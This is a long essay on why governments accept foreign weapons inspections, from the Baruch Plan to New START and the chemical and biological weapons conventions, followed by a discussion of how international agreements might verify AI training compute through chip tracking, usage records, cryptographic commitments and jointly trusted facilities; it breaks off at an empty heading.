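Governments often resent inspections that other governments don't face. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* reports that when Iraq agreed in September 2002 to readmit inspectors, it demanded respect for its sovereignty and insisted that the United Nations apply the same disarmament rules to Israel. This may have been partly an excuse for delay, but many outside Iraq shared the complaint about unequal treatment. The same inequality is central to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires comprehensive safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons.

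In 1963, Kennedy offered the Soviet Union the same right to inspect suspicious events that he sought for the United States, but Khrushchev still refused. Moscow could already learn a great deal about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings, whereas the Soviet Union depended on secrecy to hide how far behind it was. When two countries allow inspections on equal terms, the weaker or more closed one gives up more, so it may need something else in return.

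## When governments have let inspectors in

Governments have admitted foreign inspectors to reactors, chemical plants and missile factories thousands of times since 1945, on widely varying terms. Some accepted inspection because a rival did too, and some because they got technology or trade in return. Others refused offers that the people making them thought were generous.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up in exchange for international control. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material. It would license and inspect less dangerous work, such as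 research reactors, and only it would be allowed to study atomic explosives.

International ownership was meant to make inspection easier. An inspector at a national enrichment plant has to work out what the plant is for. If only the Authority could lawfully run such a plant, anyone else's would be a violation whatever its purpose, which Baruch called "an unambiguous danger signal". The idea came from a group of consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whose Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 had concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. They also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

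The consultants had left out enforcement because they did not want to appear to distrust the Soviet Union. Baruch made it central to his plan. He wanted penalties for possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants, interfering with its work or running a dangerous project without its licence. He estimated that a country that seized a plant could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That left little time for debate, so he proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto a punishment.

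The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then arrange for checking. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

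#### Why the Soviet Union refused

The Soviet Union objected strongly to the order of steps in Baruch's plan. The plan began with a survey of uranium and thorium, which would have revealed Soviet resources, and possibly targets for American bombers, while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process after the survey and lost little. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He thought the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that his own government was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

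Soviet officials also expected the United States to control the Authority in practice, since it and its allies dominated the United Nations. The Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes this as one of the few recorded private exchanges in the talks. The Americans would not disarm first because they were demobilising their army and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack in Europe.

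The veto received more attention than it deserved. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, including by declaring war, whatever the Security Council did. Giving up the veto would not have made a war against a great power easier to fight. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

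In November 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested offering permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. The proposal placed these bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* discusses the two men's cables but does not treat the offer as evidence that they wanted an agreement. A few weeks earlier, a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. At the end of December the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The approval had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council.

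Better terms would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several reasons was enough to make the talks fail. They suggest that an agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as rough equality between the United States and the Soviet Union in both nuclear and conventional forces.

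### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less of the countries that already had the bomb than of other members. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promised not to help others get nuclear weapons but could keep their own. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept comprehensive safeguards.

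In return, the treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The five also undertook to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race, though without a deadline. Many countries gained a further benefit not written in the treaty, the assurance that their neighbours would be inspected too. US allies such as West Germany and Japan could also rely on American nuclear protection.

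Each of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has made a "voluntary offer", which lists civilian plants that the IAEA may inspect. The agency visits only a few of them. President Johnson made the American offer in December 1967 to answer complaints from West German and other industrialists, who feared that inspection would burden them but not their American competitors. His offer excluded anything of direct significance to national security, so it gave other countries no check on American weapons.

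Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including France and China in 1992, but India, Pakistan and Israel never have. India has long argued that the treaty discriminates between countries that tested before an arbitrary date and those that did not. It also had a military reason to stay out, because China tested its first bomb in 1964, two years after the two countries fought a border war. Pakistan would not join without India. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, regards them as protection against much larger hostile neighbours.

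South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, only after it had decided to give up its nuclear weapons. It had built six bombs, which it dismantled as the Cold War ended and its troops left Angola. In 1993 its president disclosed the programme, and the government gave IAEA inspectors wide access to its former weapons sites and records. Because South Africa no longer wanted a bomb, it had no weapons programme to lose to inspections, and inspectors could confirm to other countries that it had disarmed.

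The bargain has weakened on both sides. According to Perkovich's *No Losers*, American and Russian stockpiles have fallen from peaks of about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads to roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each. But of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only these two have ever negotiated limits on their own arsenals. The penalty for refusing the treaty also shrank. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters made an exception for India, letting it buy reactors and fuel once it put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. India kept the other eight, and its weapons, outside inspection. The exception brought more Indian plants under safeguards, but it also gave India much of the trade that other countries had renounced the bomb to get.

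### Americans and Russians in each other's bases

The Soviet Union first agreed to foreign military inspections on its territory in September 1986, when 35 countries meeting in Stockholm adopted rules for observing and inspecting large military exercises. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, went much further by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

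By the last months of the INF Treaty talks, the United States and the Soviet Union had partly swapped their traditional roles on inspection. An American participant quoted in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016) recalled that the Soviets had begun taking positions that seemed more open than the American ones, though he doubted they were ready to carry out some of them. In August 1987 the United States gave Soviet negotiators narrower inspection demands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Banning the whole class of missiles made narrower inspections easier to accept, because even one missile found after the deadline would be a violation and inspectors did not need to know the total.

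#### What the inspectors did

In July 1988, American and Soviet inspectors began checking each side's declaration of its missiles and sites. They then watched the two countries destroy 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union gave up more missiles, but it got the United States to give up the Pershing II, which could reach the western Soviet Union from West Germany in about ten minutes.

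The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the rules for later visits. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, a total of 185. Visits to check declarations, watch the destruction of missiles or confirm that a site had closed were additional. Over 13 years the United States carried out 851 inspections at 133 Soviet facilities, while the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540 at 31 American ones. That is an average of about six inspections per Soviet facility and 17 per American one.

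Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, in the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20. The plant still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one from the SS-20, so the inspectors checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah, and the treaty did not give either group free access to the inside of the plant.

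Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia's foreign ministry said at the time that the experience had been valuable for other agreements, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001). Russia later violated the treaty by deploying a new banned missile. The right to inspect had expired by then, but even continued visits to the old declared sites might well have missed a missile that Russia developed elsewhere.

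#### New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) extended inspection to long-range missiles and bombers. It expired in December 2009, and its replacement, New START, entered into force on 5 February 2011. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

In up to ten of those inspections, inspectors could go to a base with deployed weapons, choose one missile and count the warheads on it. The hosts first covered the warheads to hide their design but leave the number visible. If the hosts said that a covered object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. The negotiators had planned these visits in such detail that they agreed inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

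Both countries made full use of their inspection rights. Each carried out all 18 permitted inspections in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At that rate, they would have carried out 324 between them by the end of the ninth year, in February 2020. They had carried out 328 when they paused inspections that March because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and inspections never resumed.

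In August 2022 the United States said it intended to resume inspections under the New START treaty. Russia responded by exempting all its facilities, saying that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The American government replied that nothing prevented them from coming. On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and his foreign ministry accused the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in the war in Ukraine. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) reports that Russia still promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits.

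Without visits, that promise was hard to check, because satellite images don't show how many warheads a missile carries. American officials later concluded only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently gave no formal answer before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

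New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades. Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that no negotiations were under way. The inspections had worked technically for nine years, and they ended because of a pandemic and a war, not because an inspector had uncovered a secret.

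### Chemical weapons: the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans a whole class of weapons under the same rules for every member. It had 190 members by 2013, according to CBW Magazine (2013). Members must declare their chemical weapons and the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. By June 2014 the OPCW had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries, the American Chemical Society reports. Joining brought a commercial advantage, because from 2000 members could no longer sell some widely used chemicals to countries outside the Convention.

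Routine visits are cooperative and go to declared sites, so they can miss activity elsewhere, as the inspections of Iraq's declared nuclear material did. The Convention therefore also lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site anywhere in another member country, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
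| Request | A member names the site, the suspected breach and its evidence, and sends them to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council |
| Next 12 hours | The Council can stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, but only if three-quarters of all members (31) vote to do so |
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The Director-General tells the accused government which site the team will visit |
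| Within 12 hours of landing | The host starts recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 36 hours of landing | The host brings the team to the edge of the site, where inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles |
| Within 108 hours of landing | The host gives access inside the area named in the request, to an extent it negotiates with the team |
| Up to 84 hours more | The team inspects, unless both sides agree to extend the visit |
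| Within 30 days of the visit | The team delivers its final report, and the Council considers whether a breach occurred and whether the accuser abused its right |

A government could have five days between learning which site would be inspected and letting inspectors inside. It might have 24 hours before it had to start recording traffic. That is enough time to drive away a small stock of shells. Removing a production line would be harder, and chemical traces can remain in pipes and drains.

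Requiring a large majority to stop an inspection is unusually favourable to the accuser. In most international bodies, a member that wants action has to win enough votes for it. Under this rule, the inspection goes ahead unless 31 governments object within half a day, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

#### Managed access

Governments accepted such a strong right of entry partly because the Convention limits what inspectors may see once inside. A host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and restrict chemical analysis to testing whether banned substances are present. It can also limit inspectors to a set number of rooms, which they choose at random. As under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a host that withholds something must try to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

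Around the end of the 1980s, British officials had tried such methods in practice inspections of their own sensitive military sites, including some that held nuclear secrets. They found that a prepared host could usually satisfy inspectors without revealing much. This is possible because inspectors who choose at random need to see only part of a site. Suppose a base has 40 similar bunkers and ten of them contain banned shells. An inspector who picks eight at random has about a 92% chance of opening at least one of the ten, and the other 32 bunkers stay closed. If only one bunker contains shells, the chance falls to 20%. Managed access is therefore better at detecting a militarily significant stock than a token one.

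#### Why nobody has used it

No government had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2021, and none is known to have done so since, despite plenty of occasions. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention in its early years but never asked for an inspection. Perkovich notes that Russia has used chemical weapons to assassinate individuals. A gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018 killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). The OPCW investigated that attack through a fact-finding mission it had set up in 2014.

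A government that accuses another and requests an inspection takes several risks. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused moved the evidence in time, the accused can claim it was cleared. The accuser may also have to reveal intelligence to name the right building, and it invites a similar request in return. Governments have come to see a request as an accusation rather than a normal procedure, so each year without one makes the next look more hostile. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but a violator has little reason to fear a right that other governments have left unused for decades.

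American law weakens the right further. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The Convention contains no such exception for challenge inspections. The Act also forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. When the Senate approved the Convention, it required officials to obtain a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for any challenge inspection that the site's owner opposes.

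No American President has had to use the power to refuse an inspection, because nobody has asked for one. But this power gives other governments an excuse to claim the same exception and makes an American request for access abroad easier to dismiss. A country with a secret programme would have a strong incentive to claim that inspection threatened its national security.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

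The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The drafters accepted this partly because biological weapons seemed to have little military value. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, and American officials thought nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent.

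Checking such a ban would have been hard in any case. Vaccine factories and weapons factories both need fermenters to grow microbes, centrifuges to concentrate them and sealed rooms to protect workers. Many dangerous microbes also occur in nature, and hospitals and laboratories keep them for legitimate study. The IAEA's method of accounting for material does not work for microbes, because a small sample can grow into a large stock and staff can destroy that stock by sterilising it. In about 2000 a Pentagon agency tested how visible a small plant would be. It bought ordinary commercial equipment, assembled it in Nevada and produced harmless bacteria that resembled a weapons agent, without attracting attention.

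The Soviet Union exploited these similarities. From the early 1970s it ran much of its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop civilian medicines and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts could not settle the cause until they examined evidence in the city after the Cold War.

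Western governments gained only partial access to the Soviet biological weapons programme, even with a defector's precise information and a change of government in Moscow. After Vladimir Pasechnik defected, the Soviet Union let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. They saw chambers for testing explosions and production capacity far beyond any plausible medical need, but their hosts denied any weapons work and offered peaceful explanations. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits, first to civilian and then to military sites. The arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s before Western experts had entered the main Russian military laboratories.

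#### The protocol of 2001

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, random visits to declared sites and short-notice investigations of suspected breaches, with managed access for the visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

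The first objection has some merit. A two-day inspection of a legitimate laboratory can confirm that it has fermenters, but the laboratory would have declared those anyway. A cheating state could run its programme at an undeclared site or clean up before an investigation.

Supporters replied that the protocol did not need to detect every violation. Declarations would have given intelligence agencies a record to check against their own observations, and a facility as large as Biopreparat's would have been hard to explain to repeated visitors. The experts who toured Biopreparat's institutes in 1991 left convinced that the Soviet explanations were false.

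American secrecy about its own work also mattered. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret biodefence projects, including the Nevada plant and an attempt to copy a Soviet germ bomblet to study it. The government considered the projects defensive and therefore legal, but inspectors from a rival state might have disagreed. The pharmaceutical industry had also lobbied against intrusive visits because it feared losing trade secrets.

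#### The AI proposal of 2025

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and would pioneer an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not explain what the system would examine or who would run it, and the Convention still has no verification system.

AI could help analysts by comparing scientific papers, equipment sales, satellite images and records of disease outbreaks across many countries, but it would not remove the obstacles of 2001. If a military laboratory does not publish its work or admit visitors, there is little evidence for software to analyse. Members would also have to agree on whose software to trust. A Russian or Chinese official would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model he could not examine. Opening the model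 to examination, however, would show cheats which signs to avoid.

### Why agreements come when they do

The obstacles to inspection change slowly, but agreements tend to come in bursts. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), attributes much of the timing to domestic politics. She argues that agreements become more likely when a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes a state's rivals less sure how it will behave. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

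Vaynman argues that uncertainty can lead governments to agree to monitoring, although political scientists usually associate uncertainty with conflict. If a government is nearly certain that its rival will cheat, it sees no agreement as worth having. If a change in the rival's politics makes honest cooperation a real possibility, the government may take the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman calls this "risking". Friendly states start out relying on informal restraint. When a change of leadership makes them less certain of each other, they "hedge" with a written agreement and light monitoring, such as exchanges of data.

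A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Suppose cooperation with an honest partner is worth 6. A partner that cheats does 10 worth of damage without monitoring, 6 under light monitoring and 2 under intrusive monitoring, which catches the cheating sooner. Light monitoring lowers the payoff by 0.5 and intrusive monitoring lowers it by 1.5, including the harm from the secrets it reveals. These numbers produce the pattern that Vaynman describes.

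| Chance that the partner will cheat | Value with no monitoring | Value with light monitoring | Value with intrusive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | Informal restraint |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 | Agreement with light monitoring |
| 50% | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Agreement with intrusive monitoring |
| 90% | −8.4 | −5.3 | −2.7 | No agreement |

Vaynman's example of risking is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room to settle the remaining issues, above all verification. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been asking similar questions about Reagan, whose party had lost the 1986 midterm elections and whose government was caught up in the Iran-Contra scandal. Vaynman argues that these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

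A simpler explanation could also be that relations had improved. Gorbachev had been in power for two and a half years and had already accepted inspections at Stockholm, so the Americans had evidence of a real change in policy as well as reasons for doubt. The Soviet collapse, which preceded the Chemical Weapons Convention, also brought both uncertainty and better relations. Cases in which a rival's politics became unpredictable without becoming friendlier would help separate the two explanations.

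Political change can also end negotiations. The biological protocol had been under discussion for six years when a new American administration rejected it in its first months. Stalin's death in 1953 and Khrushchev's fall in 1964 did not bring inspectors to Soviet bases. These cases do not refute Vaynman, who claims only that political change makes agreements more likely on average. But a government cannot count on a rival's next crisis to produce a treaty. Perkovich puts more weight on domestic obstacles, arguing that leaders will not compromise with a foreign adversary when doing so would hurt them more at home than it would help them abroad.

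### What made inspection acceptable

The usual explanations for why a government lets inspectors in are reciprocity, benefits, managed access and low military value. The cases above support some of these explanations more than others.

| Proposal | Equal duties? | Main benefit to the inspected state | Protection for secrets | Military cost of accepting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Only at the end of the process | Eventual American disarmament, peaceful atomic energy | Little | Very high for the Soviet Union | Refused |
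| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | Nuclear trade, inspected neighbours | Visits to agreed points | Low for most, high for the states that stayed out | Nearly all joined |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Removal of the rival's missiles | Listed sites only | Moderate, since both kept long-range weapons | Accepted |
| New START | Yes | Limits on the rival, predictability | Covered warheads, fixed quotas | Low | Accepted until Russia closed its sites |
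| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, apart from national exceptions | Chemical trade, rivals' disarmament | Managed access | Low for most | Routine visits accepted, challenge inspections unused |
| Biological protocol | Yes | More information about rivals | Managed access | Possible exposure of biodefence work | Rejected by the United States |

Equal duties were essential to agreements between the two superpowers. In 2022, Russia justified closing its bases to inspectors by complaining that its own inspectors could not travel. But more than 180 countries accepted the unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States rejected a biological weapons protocol that would have applied equally to everyone. Equal duties matter most to states that see themselves as equals and could do without the agreement.

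Access to reactors and trade in chemicals persuaded governments that had little use for the weapons, and no bomb programme to give up, to accept inspectors. It did not persuade India, Pakistan or Israel, and the promise of peaceful atomic energy did not persuade Stalin.

Managed access solved the narrower problem of protecting secrets, such as a warhead design or an industrial process, for governments that already wanted an agreement. Covers served this purpose under New START. The biological protocol had similar provisions, but the United States still judged the risk too high, because the information a biodefence laboratory needs to keep secret may be the same information an inspector needs to confirm that its research on a dangerous microbe is defensive.

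Low military value is the explanation that best fits the outcomes. States accepted inspectors when neither losing the weapon nor revealing what inspectors would learn seriously threatened their security. The United States had decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons before the Convention existed. Under New START, each side kept enough warheads on hidden submarines to retaliate even if the other cheated or learned the layout of its bases, a reserve that Stalin lacked in 1946.

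The problem with this explanation is that governments judge military value for themselves and can keep their judgement secret. In 1972 American officials regarded biological weapons as nearly useless and accepted a ban even though nobody could check compliance. Soviet officials signed the same treaty but expanded their biological weapons programme.

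## Monitoring the computing power behind AI

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, the computing power that trains or runs a model. Compute is the easiest of the three for outsiders to observe, because the chips behind the largest models fill warehouses, and somebody has to make, sell, deliver and power them. Data and algorithms fit on a disk that somebody could carry out of a building unnoticed.

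Large power supplies are also hard to hide, but electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean prying into businesses with no connection to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) favors counting chips for this reason. AI chips also outperform most other hardware by so much that a developer can't easily do without them, although *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the most powerful consumer graphics chips come close to matching them. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors would have few factories to watch.

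Inspectors could count chips much as the IAEA counts enriched uranium. But a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same afterwards, and it can be used to answer customers' questions the next day. A chip count shows only what a country could do with its chips, so inspectors would also need evidence of how the chips were used.

### The size of a large training run

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Regulators measure the effort in total arithmetic operations, and several use 10^26 as a threshold. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, manages about this in training, which is roughly 40% of its maximum speed. The time needed is:

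10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 30,000 of these chips would need about 96 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site would use 42 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. With chips two and a half times as fast, the developer would need only 12,000 to finish in the same time.

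### From counting chips to proving what they did

A full check on such a run would have seven links. Some already exist for other purposes, but nobody has joined them into a working system.

| Link | What it would establish | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many AI chips a country has | Proposed; owners keep their own records |
| Declared sites | Where the chips are | Proposed; inspectors could start with existing methods if governments admitted them |
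| Satellite and power checks | Whether large sites are missing from the declaration | Satellites exist; power sensors for checking how chips are used are at the research stage |
| Records of use | What the chips did | Exist inside companies; independent checking is proposed |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether the records are true | Security features exist on some chips; separate devices are prototypes |
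| Jointly trusted facility | Whether the work obeyed the rule | Proposed |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether insiders know of anything else | Exist in other fields and under some national laws; proposed for an international AI agreement |

#### Chips and sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to track chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This could begin at once if governments allowed it. Alternatively, each chip could report its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign its answer with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another computer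 answer in the chip's place, so this method needs chips that are much harder to tamper with.

Small errors in the inventory could matter a great deal. If a country had three million chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 30,000 would be enough for the training run above. Scher and Thiergart therefore want to follow chips from the factory onwards and prevent smuggling, rather than search for secret data centres later.

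Owners would also declare where their chips are. Baker and colleagues consider this much less sensitive than declaring what the chips do, because a list of buildings contains no trade secrets. The list could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Other governments could use satellites to check the list. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access, those that need the suspected country's permission, and those that need special rules on hardware. Satellite imagery is in the first group. A 42-megawatt site has cooling equipment and electrical connections that analysts can look for in the images. Ten sites of 4.2 megawatts each would be much harder to tell apart from ordinary industrial buildings.

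Satellites also can't show whether the chips inside a building are training a model or serving customers, so Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence. Power sensors next to the chips would reveal more, because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be enough if a government were trying to disguise the work.

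#### Records of use

Companies already log much of what their chips do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes turning these logs into evidence that outsiders can check. For each job, the company would record who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and details such as the model, code or data. Software and staff would then separate research that makes AI more capable from all other work. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish a report with the totals and descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from the other work. An outside auditor would check the report.

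Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat. With extra auditing measures, they estimate that the error could stay at about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. A company with 100,000 chips has 9.6 million chip-days in 96 days. Six percent of that is 576,000 chip-days, enough for about 2 × 10^25 operations. The auditor could therefore rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations in that period, but not one of 2 × 10^25.

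No company has adopted the whole proposal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. For now, the company reports the figures itself, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

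#### Proof of what the chips ran

Cryptography can stop a company from rewriting its records later. A "cryptographic commitment" is a short string computed from a file. The string does not reveal the file's contents, but any change to the file would produce a different string. If a developer hands over the string today and the file next year, an inspector can recompute the string to confirm that the file has not changed.

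A commitment does not prove that the file was true, because a developer could commit to a convincing record of work that its chips never did. The hardware itself therefore has to produce the commitment, and Harack and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

One approach relies on security features inside the AI chip. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved system software. "Confidential Computing" lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data while neither sees the other's. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this, and the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have used such features in a pilot test of an AI model. An article in Lawfare argues that others could apply the same approach at scale today.

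Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. Both views can be right, because they concern different opponents. A company trying to win its customers' trust has little reason to attack its own chips, but a government hiding a forbidden run has strong reasons to, and it has laboratories, skilled staff and unlimited time alone with the hardware. Designing better chips would take years and probably need the help of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Inspectors also can't examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could never be sure that a particular chip had no hidden functions.

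The other way is to attach separate devices to the cables between chips, where they would record commitments to all the data that passes. These "network taps" can be much simpler than AI chips. Rival countries could make them together in an older factory, or test them thoroughly after production. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues thought several months of focused work might be enough to design, build and deploy such devices, though they said the cost and difficulty of using them at scale were unknown.

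Progress has been slower, perhaps because few people are working on it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after July 2026, describes a pilot with network taps on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes its results, including failures. This account comes from the developers, so the public test results should provide better evidence. But a rack holds far fewer chips than the 30,000 in the example.

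Mathematical proofs might one day reduce the need for trusted devices. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such proofs have usually taken far more computation than the work they certify, which makes them impractical for a whole training run.

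#### A facility that both sides trust

Somebody still has to compare the commitments with the real code, data and weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and guard together. The check would work as follows:

1. During training, the developer's hardware produces commitments to the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model.
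2. The developer later sends the encrypted originals to the neutral facility.
3. The facility confirms that the originals match the commitments.
4. It runs parts of the training again and tests whether the work obeyed the rule.
5. Only the result leaves the building, ideally just "pass" or "fail".

Repeating only part of the training reduces the computation needed to check it. Suppose the developer divides the 2.9 million chip-days into 10,000 equal segments and falsifies 5% of them. If the facility re-ran 45 segments chosen at random, it would have a 90% chance of picking at least one false segment. This would take about 13,000 chip-days, or 13 days for a facility with 1,000 chips. The facility would also have to recognise the false segment. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the test has to allow small discrepancies without accepting falsified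 results.

Once the facility has confirmed what most of the chips were doing, inspectors can add up the unexplained chip time. If there is too little for a forbidden run, they don't need to know how the developer used it.

In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the facility would raise the chance of detecting a violation while giving a rival very little extra information it could use in an attack. This makes it the most attractive link politically, but it is among the least developed. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Both sides would have to trust every chip in the building, including chips that one of them had probably designed. They would also have to agree on a location, even though the host country might seize the building if the agreement collapsed.

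#### What the staff know

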